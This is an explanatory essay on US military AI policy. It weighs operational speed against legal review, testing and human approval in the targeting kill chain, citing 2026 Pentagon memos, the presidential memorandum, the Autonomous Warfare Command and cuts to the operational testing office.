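# Speed versus compliance in military AI: the pressures toward full automation

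## What is being automated and what compliance requires

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find and rank targets, plan operations and steer weapons. In the United States, the flagship software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project the Department of Defense began in 2017. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel used it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A force that takes people out of such work gains speed and saves labour, but it runs a greater risk of unlawful strikes, accidents, damage to its reputation and crises that escalate before anyone can stop them. Officers, officials, companies and campaigners disagree about how much checking a force can safely give up.

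Full automation means that a system decides and acts with no person approving individual decisions. Compliance is the set of legal reviews, tests, security approvals and human authorisations that an organisation must complete before it fields or uses a system.

### One strike, step by step

A commander might have to decide whether to bomb a disused community centre that may hold enemy rockets. The sequence from finding such a target to checking the result of the attack is called the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, follows an attack on such a building. Airwars invented the war and wrote the story as a warning, but it is a good guide to where software enters the kill chain.

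In the find step, sensors pick up something that deserves a closer look. In Airwars's scenario, algorithms compare satellite images and flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including the community centre, where unmarked trucks come and go. Real software already does this. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes computer-vision models that find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark each with a yellow box.

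Fixing a target means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. In the story, a phone enters the watched area, and a machine translation of an intercepted text message contains the words "launching soon". A scoring system rates the phone's owner at seven out of ten, the threshold for classifying someone as a member of the enemy army. An analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating, runs out of time to examine the evidence, and confirms the rating. In the track step, sensors follow the target, and if they lose it, the analysts may have to fix it again.

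Most of the legal work happens in the target step. Staff check the building against a no-strike list, choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and ask for approval. Maven can propose and rank the aircraft or other assets available for the strike. A user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Engaging means sending the order to whoever operates the weapon. Sensors then show what is left of the building, so the commander can decide whether to hit it again.

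Software can therefore contribute at every step. According to CSIS, people still validate the labels the software attaches, and a person still orders the strike. David Deptula, a retired general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, summed up the official position in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* by saying that what matters is whether AI supports the kill chain or controls it.

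### Weapons that select and software that recommends

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one that a person can stop before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group but a model of tank does not, so a drone sent to hunt any tank of a certain model is autonomous, even though a person picked the model.

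A second set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can intervene. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) quotes a definition of such weapons as ones that select targets and deliver force while an operator keeps the power to override them. Operator-supervised weapons are therefore on-the-loop weapons. They also count as full automation, because nobody approves the individual shot.

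US policy permits such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the Pentagon has deliberately left without a fixed definition. Britain's equivalent is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication. Many states and campaigners want a stricter rule, meaningful human control, which would require people to understand and govern each use of force.

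Unlike these weapons, Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans but does not itself fire. The Pentagon's directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it does not cover most of what happened to the community centre before the bomb fell. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this boundary is in the wrong place. It proposes counting any software that can select targets and direct force without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon system, whatever munition does the damage.

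A weapon's category also depends on how its owner operates it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. Its users therefore reportedly operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. They have reason to do so, because such systems can be hacked, hit the wrong target or encounter conditions their designers did not foresee. However, a force that owns a drone like this could move to full automation by issuing new instructions, without acquiring new aircraft.

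### The checks and the time they take

Legal review, testing and security approval take place before a weapon or program reaches a unit, so they delay fielding but do not lengthen individual strikes. In a legal review, lawyers assess whether a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. If an autonomous weapon needs senior approval, lawyers review it twice, first in preliminary form before formal development and again before fielding.

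Test and evaluation measures whether a system works as claimed, and how it fails, in realistic conditions that include an enemy trying to fool it. Corn, who teaches law at American University, said in a report published by the Oregon station KTVZ that commanders need "a confidence level" that a system will stay within the law. Testing causes repeated delays because changes to a system after its first operational tests call for further testing, and AI developers change their software often.

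Authority to operate is the security approval a system needs before it can run on a government network, and it is meant to keep out intruders and faulty code. The delay it causes is hard to separate from the time the engineering takes. When the Pentagon fell out with the supplier of Maven's language model in 2026, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work and that he could not simply switch on others. The Pentagon's directive sets no deadline for legal review or testing, and the department's leaders are impatient with approvals generally. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a November 2026 memo from the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, aims to reform "historically lengthy" approvals for counter-drone weapons.

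The remaining checks apply to the strike itself. Positive identification guards against hitting the wrong target. Analysts study how the target looks, what signals it emits and how it behaves. Sensors have to spend time watching it, which sometimes keeps them from watching another target.

The next step is to weigh civilian harm. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (IHL is international humanitarian law) separates three decisions: whether the target is a military objective, whether the attack is proportionate, and which precautions to take. An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Defense Daily explains that planners inform this judgement by comparing the likely effects of different weapons and recommending ways to reduce the damage. The estimate is specialist work, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff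 (2026) run a five-day qualification course for it. The Air Force warns that the target step can be the longest in the chain because it has so many requirements.

Last, the commander's approval makes an identifiable person answerable for the strike. How long approval takes depends on how far up the chain of command the request must go. Commanders can delegate the authority to an operations centre or even an aircrew, while some sensitive targets need approval from above the joint force commander.

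The Air Force normally needs 72 to 96 hours to prepare each day's orders for strikes planned in advance. For a target that appears during the day, it may have only minutes. The community centre could be either kind of target. In one Air Force example, crews watch a fixed building that becomes a target only when a certain person, group or piece of equipment arrives. Much of the 72 to 96 hours is spent matching aircraft, crews and munitions to targets, so a force that dropped every check would still need considerable time to prepare.

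### Four pressures, each with two directions

Operational speed is the most obvious pressure on whoever decides which checks to keep. Soldiers speak of tempo, the rate at which a force completes decisions and actions. In 2026 US forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, that Task & Purpose quoted. Skipping checks can also waste time, because a strike that a crew must repeat takes longer than one that staff checked first. The Air Force lists redundant attacks and ill-suited munitions among the risks of shortening the time for a decision.

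Staff costs favour automation. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the best targeting cell of the Iraq invasion, which had drawn on more than 2,000. But a force that can nominate targets faster than industry can replace missiles has a reason to be selective. Stanley said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that the Iran war showed the Pentagon lacked a good way to match its plans to a 90-day view of its munitions stocks.

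Suppliers to Project Maven have risked their reputations both by taking part and by limiting how the military can use their technology. Google left the programme in 2018 after its employees protested. Anthropic, whose language model Maven came to rely on, refused in 2026 to drop contract terms that barred the model's use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* traces the dispute to January, when Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

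The long-term pressure is strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. *Defining Autonomy* treats autonomy as a foundation of deterrence and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is already fielding autonomous systems and learning from each engagement. INSS's *Losing the Loop*, from the Pentagon's National Defense University, warns that autonomy can instead raise the risk of escalation. A system that acts on incomplete data, or on data confirmed only by its own earlier outputs, can look precise while its effects drift away from what commanders intended.

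### Automation that nobody orders

A force can reach full automation without any commander deciding to adopt it. The process starts when software increases the number of recommendations that people must review. If it produces ten times as many, and the number of reviewers and their hours stay the same, each recommendation gets a tenth of the review time.

In the exercise, the corps used 20 people in place of 2,000, or one per cent of the staff. Much of the work this removed was drudgery. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before such software people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software had removed all the gathering and nothing else, 3 per cent of the staff would still have been needed, three times as many as the corps used. The comparison is weak evidence, because the two figures come from different settings and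 Cukor's is a rule of thumb, but it suggests that some of the reduction in staff came from human analysis, either because people did less of it or because software took it over.

After accepting several hundred sound recommendations, and having to explain every refusal, a person will come to approve them out of habit. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that supervision becomes "rubber-stamping" because of short decision windows, the gap between machine and human speed, and automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In the last step, which can look like a minor administrative change, strikes no longer require approval and go ahead unless someone vetoes them. No person then approves each strike, though the staff, screens and job titles may be the same as before.

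American doctrine may be moving toward greater automation. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger part in designating targets, according to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and described in Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026). The software company SoftwareSeni, in its commentary *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, interprets the revision to mean that commanders will monitor strikes that AI initiates and may have only seconds to veto them. This is one reading of the doctrine, which the Pentagon has not released. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September were already warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

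There are four competing positions on what to do. Advocates of speed hold that the slower force loses, so every check must justify the time it takes. President Trump took their side in June 2026 when he told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2026). Advocates of testing would let forces automate as much as realistic trials can support, but would not let them field a system before it has been through those trials. Campaigners such as Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), want decisions about the use of force to stay under meaningful human control. Advocates of restraint between states reply that no army will stay cautious for long while its rivals race, so governments must agree to limit the competition itself.

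## The case for speed

Advocates of speed start from a theory of combat developed by John Boyd (1927–1997), an American fighter pilot and instructor. He described fighting as a cycle in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. Soldiers call this the OODA loop. The side that completes the cycle faster acts before its rival has understood the situation.

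### Boyd's cycle

In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a collection of his briefing slides, Boyd began with dogfights. If a pilot can lose and regain speed and height faster than a pursuer, the pilot can turn hard, make the pursuer fly past, and begin the next manoeuvre while the pursuer is still reacting to the turn. Boyd saw the same pattern in the F-86 fighter's record against the MiG-15 in Korea, Germany's defeat of France in 1940 and an Israeli raid in 1976. He thought the losers could not form an accurate picture of events, so they grew confused and overreacted or underreacted. In *The Essence of Strategy*, Richards (2017) reduces the method to changing the situation faster than the other side can understand it, and then changing it again.

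Suppose one force needs ten minutes for a full cycle, from observing to acting, and its enemy needs thirty. By the time the enemy acts at half past twelve on something it saw at noon, the faster force has acted three times, and the enemy is responding to a situation that no longer exists. If the enemy cuts its cycle to ten minutes, the advantage disappears, which is why advocates of speed talk about a race.

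The same arithmetic explains why human approval comes under pressure. Suppose the ten minutes consist of seven for observing and orienting, two for deciding and one for acting. Software that sorts sensor data might cut the seven minutes to thirty seconds. The cycle would then take three and a half minutes, and the two-minute decision would go from a fifth of the total to more than half. Approving a strike would take as long as before, but it would now be the obvious step to shorten next.

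Boyd's theory favours speed in a force that has understood its situation, because a force that orients itself quickly but wrongly repeats its mistake more often. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, calls it an over-simplification to read him as saying that the quicker side always wins. Boyd also wanted to slow the enemy down by obscuring what it could see. Grant Hammond, who wrote the introduction to Boyd's slides, says that Boyd's idea of rapidity included knowing when to slow down. The outnumbered Mongol armies that Boyd admired had better intelligence and communications than their enemies, as well as faster horsemen.

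### Missiles, jammers and cheap drones

Missile defence is the clearest practical case for automation. The curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until it is close. A radar mounted at 20 metres can first detect a missile flying 3 metres above the water from about 25 km away. The missile covers that distance in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 25 seconds at 1,000 metres per second. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a US Navy training text, puts the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at less than a minute.

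If an officer takes 20 seconds to approve the shot, the slower missile travels 6 km and is still 19 km away, while the faster one travels 20 km and is only 5 km away. If the ship's interceptor also flies at 1,000 metres per second, it meets the faster missile 2.5 km from the ship, and a miss leaves two and a half seconds before impact. If the ship had fired immediately, they would have met at 12.5 km, perhaps with enough time for a second attempt. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, a 1993 paper by Ousborne of Johns Hopkins University, adds that debris from a very close interception can still damage the ship.

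Ousborne's solution was to have operators exercise their judgement before an attack, by setting rules for the combat system, instead of reacting to each missile. Navies have worked this way for decades. Defense One (2025) notes that the Phalanx gun, which American warships carry as a last defence, finds incoming objects by radar and fires without human approval. NAVSEA, which equips the US Navy's ships, describes such close-in weapons as built to respond faster than humans can.

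The attack on the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf in 1987 shows what can happen when a ship's automatic gun is not ready to fire. According to a timeline from Station HYPO, a naval history website, an Iraqi jet launched its first missile at 21:07 from 22.5 nautical miles (about 42 km) away, two minutes from impact. A lookout saw the launch but took it for a distant object on the surface. At 21:08 an officer allowed the crew to put the ship's automatic gun, the Phalanx, on standby. At 21:09 the lookout reported a missile, but the report never reached that officer, and the missile hit. The attack killed 37 sailors. Advocates of speed can fairly say that the crew wasted the two minutes it had, though an automatic gun would have helped only if the crew had already switched it on, and the crew did not know it was under attack.

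Ship defence is also an unusually easy case. The target is an object flying at the ship, and Defense One acknowledged that the risk of hitting someone else is low at sea but higher at a base beside a city. American policy already permits weapons like the Phalanx, so the argument from missile defence justifies extending that permission to similar threats, such as drone swarms. It does little to justify automating attacks on targets that won't move in the next hour, such as buildings.

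Jamming is a reason to automate attacks as well. A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. A jammer drowns out the commands with noise on the same frequency. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of distance, so if the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 1 km away, the drone receives the noise a hundred times more strongly than the commands. Defenders put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the link is weakest in the last stretch of the attack, and a drone that cannot finish alone will often fail there.

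How much autonomy a drone needs depends on when it loses its link to the pilot. If the pilot has already picked out a particular tank, software only has to hold the drone on course, and under the Pentagon's definitions the weapon stays semi-autonomous. If the link fails before anyone has found a target, the drone must find and choose one itself or return without attacking. A drone that chooses its own target is fully autonomous, and nobody can supervise it because a supervisor would need the same link to intervene. Russian and Ukrainian crews partly avoid the problem by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, though the cable limits the drone's range.

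The remaining practical argument is about money and people. According to the opening statement at a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), drones weighing less than 20 pounds, which armies buy cheaply in very large numbers, are central to reconnaissance and strikes in Ukraine, and American industry and the Pentagon are years behind in making them. Defense One reports that US forces increasingly rely on expensive missiles to shoot such threats down. At invented but reasonable prices, a hundred attacking drones at $20,000 each cost $2 million, and stopping each with a $1 million missile costs $100 million. Soldiers call this comparison the cost exchange. At that rate, a defender could run out of missiles even after winning every engagement.

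Cheap drones give a force an advantage only if it does not need a pilot for each one. Keeping a thousand drones in the air around the clock, with pilots on eight-hour shifts, takes 3,000 pilots. If software does the flying and one person supervises fifty drones, it takes 60 supervisors. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially where armies use swarms. Supervisors could still approve each strike, but if each drone finds one possible target an hour, they would have 72 seconds per target, even if they did nothing else.

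### The lives that delay costs

Critics of automation usually focus on the people a faulty system might kill, but advocates of speed argue that keeping a useful system in testing also harms the soldiers and civilians it would have protected. These victims are harder to count because investigators do not identify them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system would save five lives a month and that testing it takes six months. Waiting would mean 30 more deaths. If the tests have a one-in-ten chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise kill 200 people, testing saves 20 lives on average, and the force should field the system at once. If the flaw would kill 400, testing saves 40 and is worth the wait. The right choice depends on these figures, and people who disagree about a particular system mostly disagree about them. The calculation also counts all deaths equally, although delay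 may kill a commander's own troops and a flawed targeting system may kill someone else's civilians.

Some of the best arguments for adoption come from people who helped write the Pentagon's safeguards. Radha Plumb ran the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and Michael Horowitz was the deputy assistant secretary responsible for emerging capabilities. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Plumb and Horowitz (2025) objected when the Pentagon moved the AI office into its research and engineering branch. They argued that the move would signal to the armed forces that AI was still an experiment, and that it would push working tools back through the ordinary budget process, which had delayed adoption before.

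Their main example was a program to connect the military's command centres. It had drawn wide criticism, but after software developers began working directly with the officers who would use it, the program produced a first usable version in eighteen months and reached commands around the world six months later. They also pointed to paperwork, where AI can draft a contract in hours instead of weeks and a mistake is much easier to put right than a mistaken strike. An institution that treats every use of AI as research is as cautious about purchasing as it should be about weapons.

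Plumb and Horowitz call the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy", because human oversight and clear accountability are what make it safe to use the tools widely. That is a good argument for fielding tools that have been validated, as they describe the command tools, but it doesn't support skipping validation. They also say these tools can save lives but give no figure, so nobody can use their example in the calculation above.

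### The January 2026 strategy

Less than five months later, Hegseth gave the same AI office much more power. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration has called the Pentagon since 2025, issued its AI strategy on 9 January as a six-page memo from Hegseth to senior officials and commanders. The memo describes military AI as a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

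Hegseth ordered the AI office to arrange with suppliers to get the newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. The reasoning is that commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's version is badly equipped. The order also limits testing, because a three-month trial cannot finish before the deadline. Testers would have to do most of their work in advance, by preparing standard tests they can rerun quickly, or keep testing after the model is in use.

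Michael's office sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning Pentagon rules that no act of Congress imposes. Hegseth's list of obstacles includes limits on data sharing, authority to operate, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. The board cannot waive the law that requires operational testing of major weapons programs before full production, and the law of war binds American forces whatever the board decides. But many software tools and cheap drones are too small to count as major programs, so their testing rests largely on internal rules. Directive 3000.09 is also internal policy, so on a plain reading the board could waive its requirements, although the memo does not mention the directive.

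The strategy also names seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader and six months to show its users a first result. Swarm Forge is to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Agent Network is to develop AI agents for work from campaign planning to kill chain execution. Breaking Defense suggested that Swarm Forge might include software that coordinates defence against missiles and drone swarms faster than people could. The AI office measures how quickly the projects deploy their tools and how long their operational cycles take, and reports monthly to the deputy secretary. For AI programs generally, it also tracks how much people use a system and how it affects the mission, and those figures are to be the main basis for future funding.

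The Pentagon's cost-assessment director also reviews the budget of any exercise or experiment that does not make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems, so commanders have a financial reason to include AI whether or not it suits what they want to practise. In the public memo, Hegseth ordered measures of speed but none of errors, so a project leader who finds a serious flaw and delays a tool may have only a worse speed figure to show for it.

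In the memo's most contested sentence, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use alignment to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend. If he meant the word in that sense, he was telling the armed forces to field systems that will sometimes do something other than what their users want, because he thought falling behind would be worse. This may be right for a model that summarises reports. For a model that ranks targets, it depends on how often the model goes wrong and what happens when it does, and Hegseth gave no estimate of either. He also applied the judgement to the whole department without distinguishing between these uses. The same memo contains the "any lawful use" order behind the dispute with Anthropic.

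The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* gives the fullest sympathetic account of the case for speed. It argues that the Pentagon has usually managed to invent new technology but has failed to spread it, which China does well. The Chinese government steers universities, state firms and commercial suppliers towards military needs. The institute cites a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related contract awards by China's armed forces in 2023 and 2024, which found state-owned firms at the centre and a growing fringe of newer suppliers. The institute argues that the United States cannot copy that system, so it has to learn and replace equipment faster, and concludes that compliance "can no longer function as a veto". The contract data show a wide supplier base, but not how many of the systems work or have reached Chinese units.

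The institute also doubts parts of the plan. Wider data sharing gives spies more to steal, the 30-day rule may tie the armed forces to the few companies that make the leading models, and each waiver may leave a problem to fix later, possibly during a war. The institute therefore wants the board to pair every waiver with continued evaluation and a record that auditors can check, neither of which the January memo requires. Doing so would keep most of the speed but add work after fielding.

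### The presidential memorandum

Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described this as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for dependence on single suppliers. He told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay, and to adapt commercial technology where they can instead of building their own.

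Most of the adoption orders had deadlines. Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in new models from several suppliers and close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. By the same date they were to start sharing data and models with one another and create a training curriculum. A plan for more computing power and a revision of Directive 3000.09 were due within 90 days. Trump also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

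Defenders of the memorandum point to its sections on assurance and accountability. The assurance section requires agencies to use AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to test it. The definitions have some substance, since robustness includes working outside the conditions a system was built for, and controllability means that people can monitor and correct a system. Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods, and the computing plan is to include a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. These provisions are evidence that the administration has not given up on testing.

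The accountability section is narrower than its title suggests. It forbids agencies from using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. It also makes commanders and agency heads answerable for meeting "these obligations", which concern the rights and privacy of Americans. The section offers nothing to a family abroad whose house an American drone has wrongly hit. Their protection lies in the general requirement to follow applicable law and in Trump's statement that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, but that statement expresses a hope about the technology and is not binding.

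In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to rights and privacy law. The charge is too sweeping for the testing provisions, which have deadlines and named officials responsible for them. It is stronger on enforcement, because the memorandum gives no one a right to sue if an agency ignores it. The strength of the safeguards will depend on how strictly officials choose to apply them, and since January those officials have also been accountable for their speed.

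### A command for autonomous warfare

The Pentagon has been trying to buy cheap autonomous systems in bulk since before Hegseth arrived. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to keep pace with China by fielding several thousand autonomous vehicles by 2026 that would be "small, smart, cheap, and many". A later body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, had a budget of roughly $226 million. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for about $54 billion for the group, some 240 times as much, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts.

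On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it will have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment normally held by the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hegseth's reasoning was closer to Boyd's than the slogan about speed suggests. He said the lesson of Ukraine was that no one type of drone wins wars and that a force needs a system built to adapt. He wants operators and engineers to work on a problem together, try a solution, and change it while the enemy is still adjusting to the last one.

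A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, runs the team with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Hegseth chose the name because English longbowmen beat a larger French army in expensive armour at Agincourt in 1415, though Vincent noted that France went on to win the war.

Vincent (2026) obtained the team's timetable, a memo dated 30 November, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. West and Strasiser were to send instructions to the forces, including orders to create careers in robotics, by 4 December. They are to consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and the Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs an act of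 Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act. The command's official mission includes "winning the cost exchange". The Army is following with its own command, which Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, traces to an order of 1 October.

In an open letter summarised in *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), West and Strasiser proposed to measure their success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution that the forces can produce in quantity, not by paperwork milestones. They added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". Their measure is better than a count of deployments because it excludes solutions that do not work, though someone still has to establish that a solution works.

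Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September comes closest to reconciling speed with compliance. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials who review requests for counter-drone equipment must now treat any delay as an operational risk. The memo also calls for a single approval process across the Pentagon that would cut the wait for authority to operate from months to days or weeks. The shorter wait applies only to systems that have already passed testing and validation, so it saves time on the paperwork after a test without determining how long the test takes.

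## The case for testing before fielding

Advocates of testing agree with Hegseth that Pentagon approvals take too long, and they want something close to fast paperwork for systems that have already passed their tests. But they would strengthen other approvals. They think a force that skips evaluation will adopt AI more slowly in the end, because soldiers avoid tools they have no reason to trust.

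Kane and Chaudhry (2026) make this argument at length in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Jordan Kane spent nine years with the US watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, and Hamza Chaudhry works on national security at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. They call the Pentagon's recent removal of internal barriers long overdue, but object that nobody built the means to absorb and check what now comes through. The pace-setting projects missed their July deadline for first demonstrations, even though the Barrier Removal Board could waive rules for them.

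### Why trust might speed adoption

Headquarters can order a unit to install a tool, but it cannot easily make an officer rely on it in combat. An officer who does not know how often the tool fails, or in what conditions, has good reason to ignore it. Realistic testing provides that information, so on this view it takes months but leads to wider use later.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a defence official's account of a warship captain who, during the US Navy's fight with the Houthis of Yemen in 2024, put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler blames a lack of doctrine and training. The case shows that distrust can delay adoption, though a better test might not have changed the captain's mind.

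The Pentagon adopted the same reasoning in 2022. Its policy on responsible AI was meant to speed adoption by overcoming hesitancy, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

The trust argument is weaker where people trust a tool too readily. Kane and Chaudhry themselves warn that people may defer to a model because it writes fluently and gives precise coordinates. If so, an untested tool can spread quickly, and testing it first delays its use. Maven already has users throughout the armed forces, but there is no recent public measurement of its accuracy. For a tool like that, the reason to test is to stop people relying on it where it fails, and speed and compliance conflict as much as the accelerators say.

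### Five shortages

Kane and Chaudhry list five things the Pentagon lacks: workforce, computing power, data, evaluation and a workable process for granting authority to operate. A board that waives rules cannot supply the first four.

The workforce shortage includes machine-learning engineers, contracting officers who know how to buy computing priced by usage, and operators who can spot fabricated model output. A new engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance. The Pentagon has not finished counting its AI staff. It told GAO in 2024 that it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but as of September 2025 it had sent no further information.

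Accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility takes six to eighteen months, or more than two years if the facility is classified or complex. The department also often pays for systems without securing the right to train AI on the data they record, so it has to do without data from its own operations.

The Pentagon mostly evaluates AI using benchmarks that suppliers provide for their own products, and it has very few people to do more. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. In May the Pentagon raised the number of suppliers of leading AI models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each supplier released a new version every three months, evaluators would have 32 versions a year to test.

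Authority to operate, the last item, can take twelve to eighteen months for a single system. Congress has told the armed services to accept one another's approvals, but Kane and Chaudhry say the services often still repeat the whole review. They cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported a wait of less than six months.

In a June memorandum, Trump asked for standard testing methods by a deadline. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the request but point out that the memorandum assigned no office or funding to the assurance work.

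### The cuts to the testing office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, would be the obvious candidate to test military AI before it is fielded. According to the Project On Government Oversight, Congress created the office in 1983, after weapons such as the M16 rifle had reached troops without adequate testing and failed in combat.

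Kane and Chaudhry write that Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half, while Steckler puts the cut at nearly three quarters. Both figures are defensible, depending on whether the cut is measured against total staff or authorised civilian posts. Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), left 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and gave the office seven days to send notices to everyone else. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the earlier total at 94 people, which makes the cut just over half. Because the office had many vacancies, the cut is larger when measured against authorised posts. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026)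 gives 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, and the 30 civilians who remained are 76 percent fewer.

The office has since regained some civilian posts, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 in January 2026. The number of programs it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Even so, there are now almost four programs for each civilian post, compared with about two before. Some programs left the oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing, so the fall overstates the loss of oversight.

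Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. But the testing required by law centres on major weapons programs, and the Pentagon buys many newer systems by a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, which falls outside the office's formal mandate. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route. Its staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. Hegseth's reorganisation also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

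GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a weapon that had. Such a case will be harder for outsiders to spot because on 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a security measure. POGO found in August that the reports were still online for anyone who knew their addresses.

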